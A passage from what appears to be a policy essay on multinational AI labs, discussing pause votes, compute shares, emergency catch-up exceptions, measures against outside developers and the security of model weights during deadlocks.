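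The time gained by stopping depends on which countries belong to the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A failed renewal vote that stops work is therefore a much stronger safeguard in a lab that includes both countries.

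*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI systems. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. If a lab without either country stopped training in a deadlock, at least 90 percent of the world's capacity would be unaffected. Its members would fall behind and gain little safety, except from accidents in their own lab. They might reasonably let a simple majority approve models that only match what others have already released, and keep the higher threshold for anything beyond that.

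Founders of a larger lab could include a similar exception for emergencies. If the inspectors confirmed that an outside developer had passed the lab's approved level, three of the five votes could allow the lab to catch up but go no further, and the permission would expire after ninety days. This exception would give supporters of faster development a reason to exaggerate every report about a rival. The inspectors' check would help limit this, although they might know very little about a secret project.

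The proposals also include ways to slow outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Forethought would share profits and access to AI with countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and cut the others off from AI-related trade. The MIRI agreement would allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Many governments would consider such attacks more dangerous than the model they were meant to stop.

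A rival might also try to steal the unfinished model during a deadlock. An outside developer that obtained the weights could finish training the model even though the lab's members had not agreed to continue. The lab would therefore need its guards and security engineers at least as much during a deadlock as during training.
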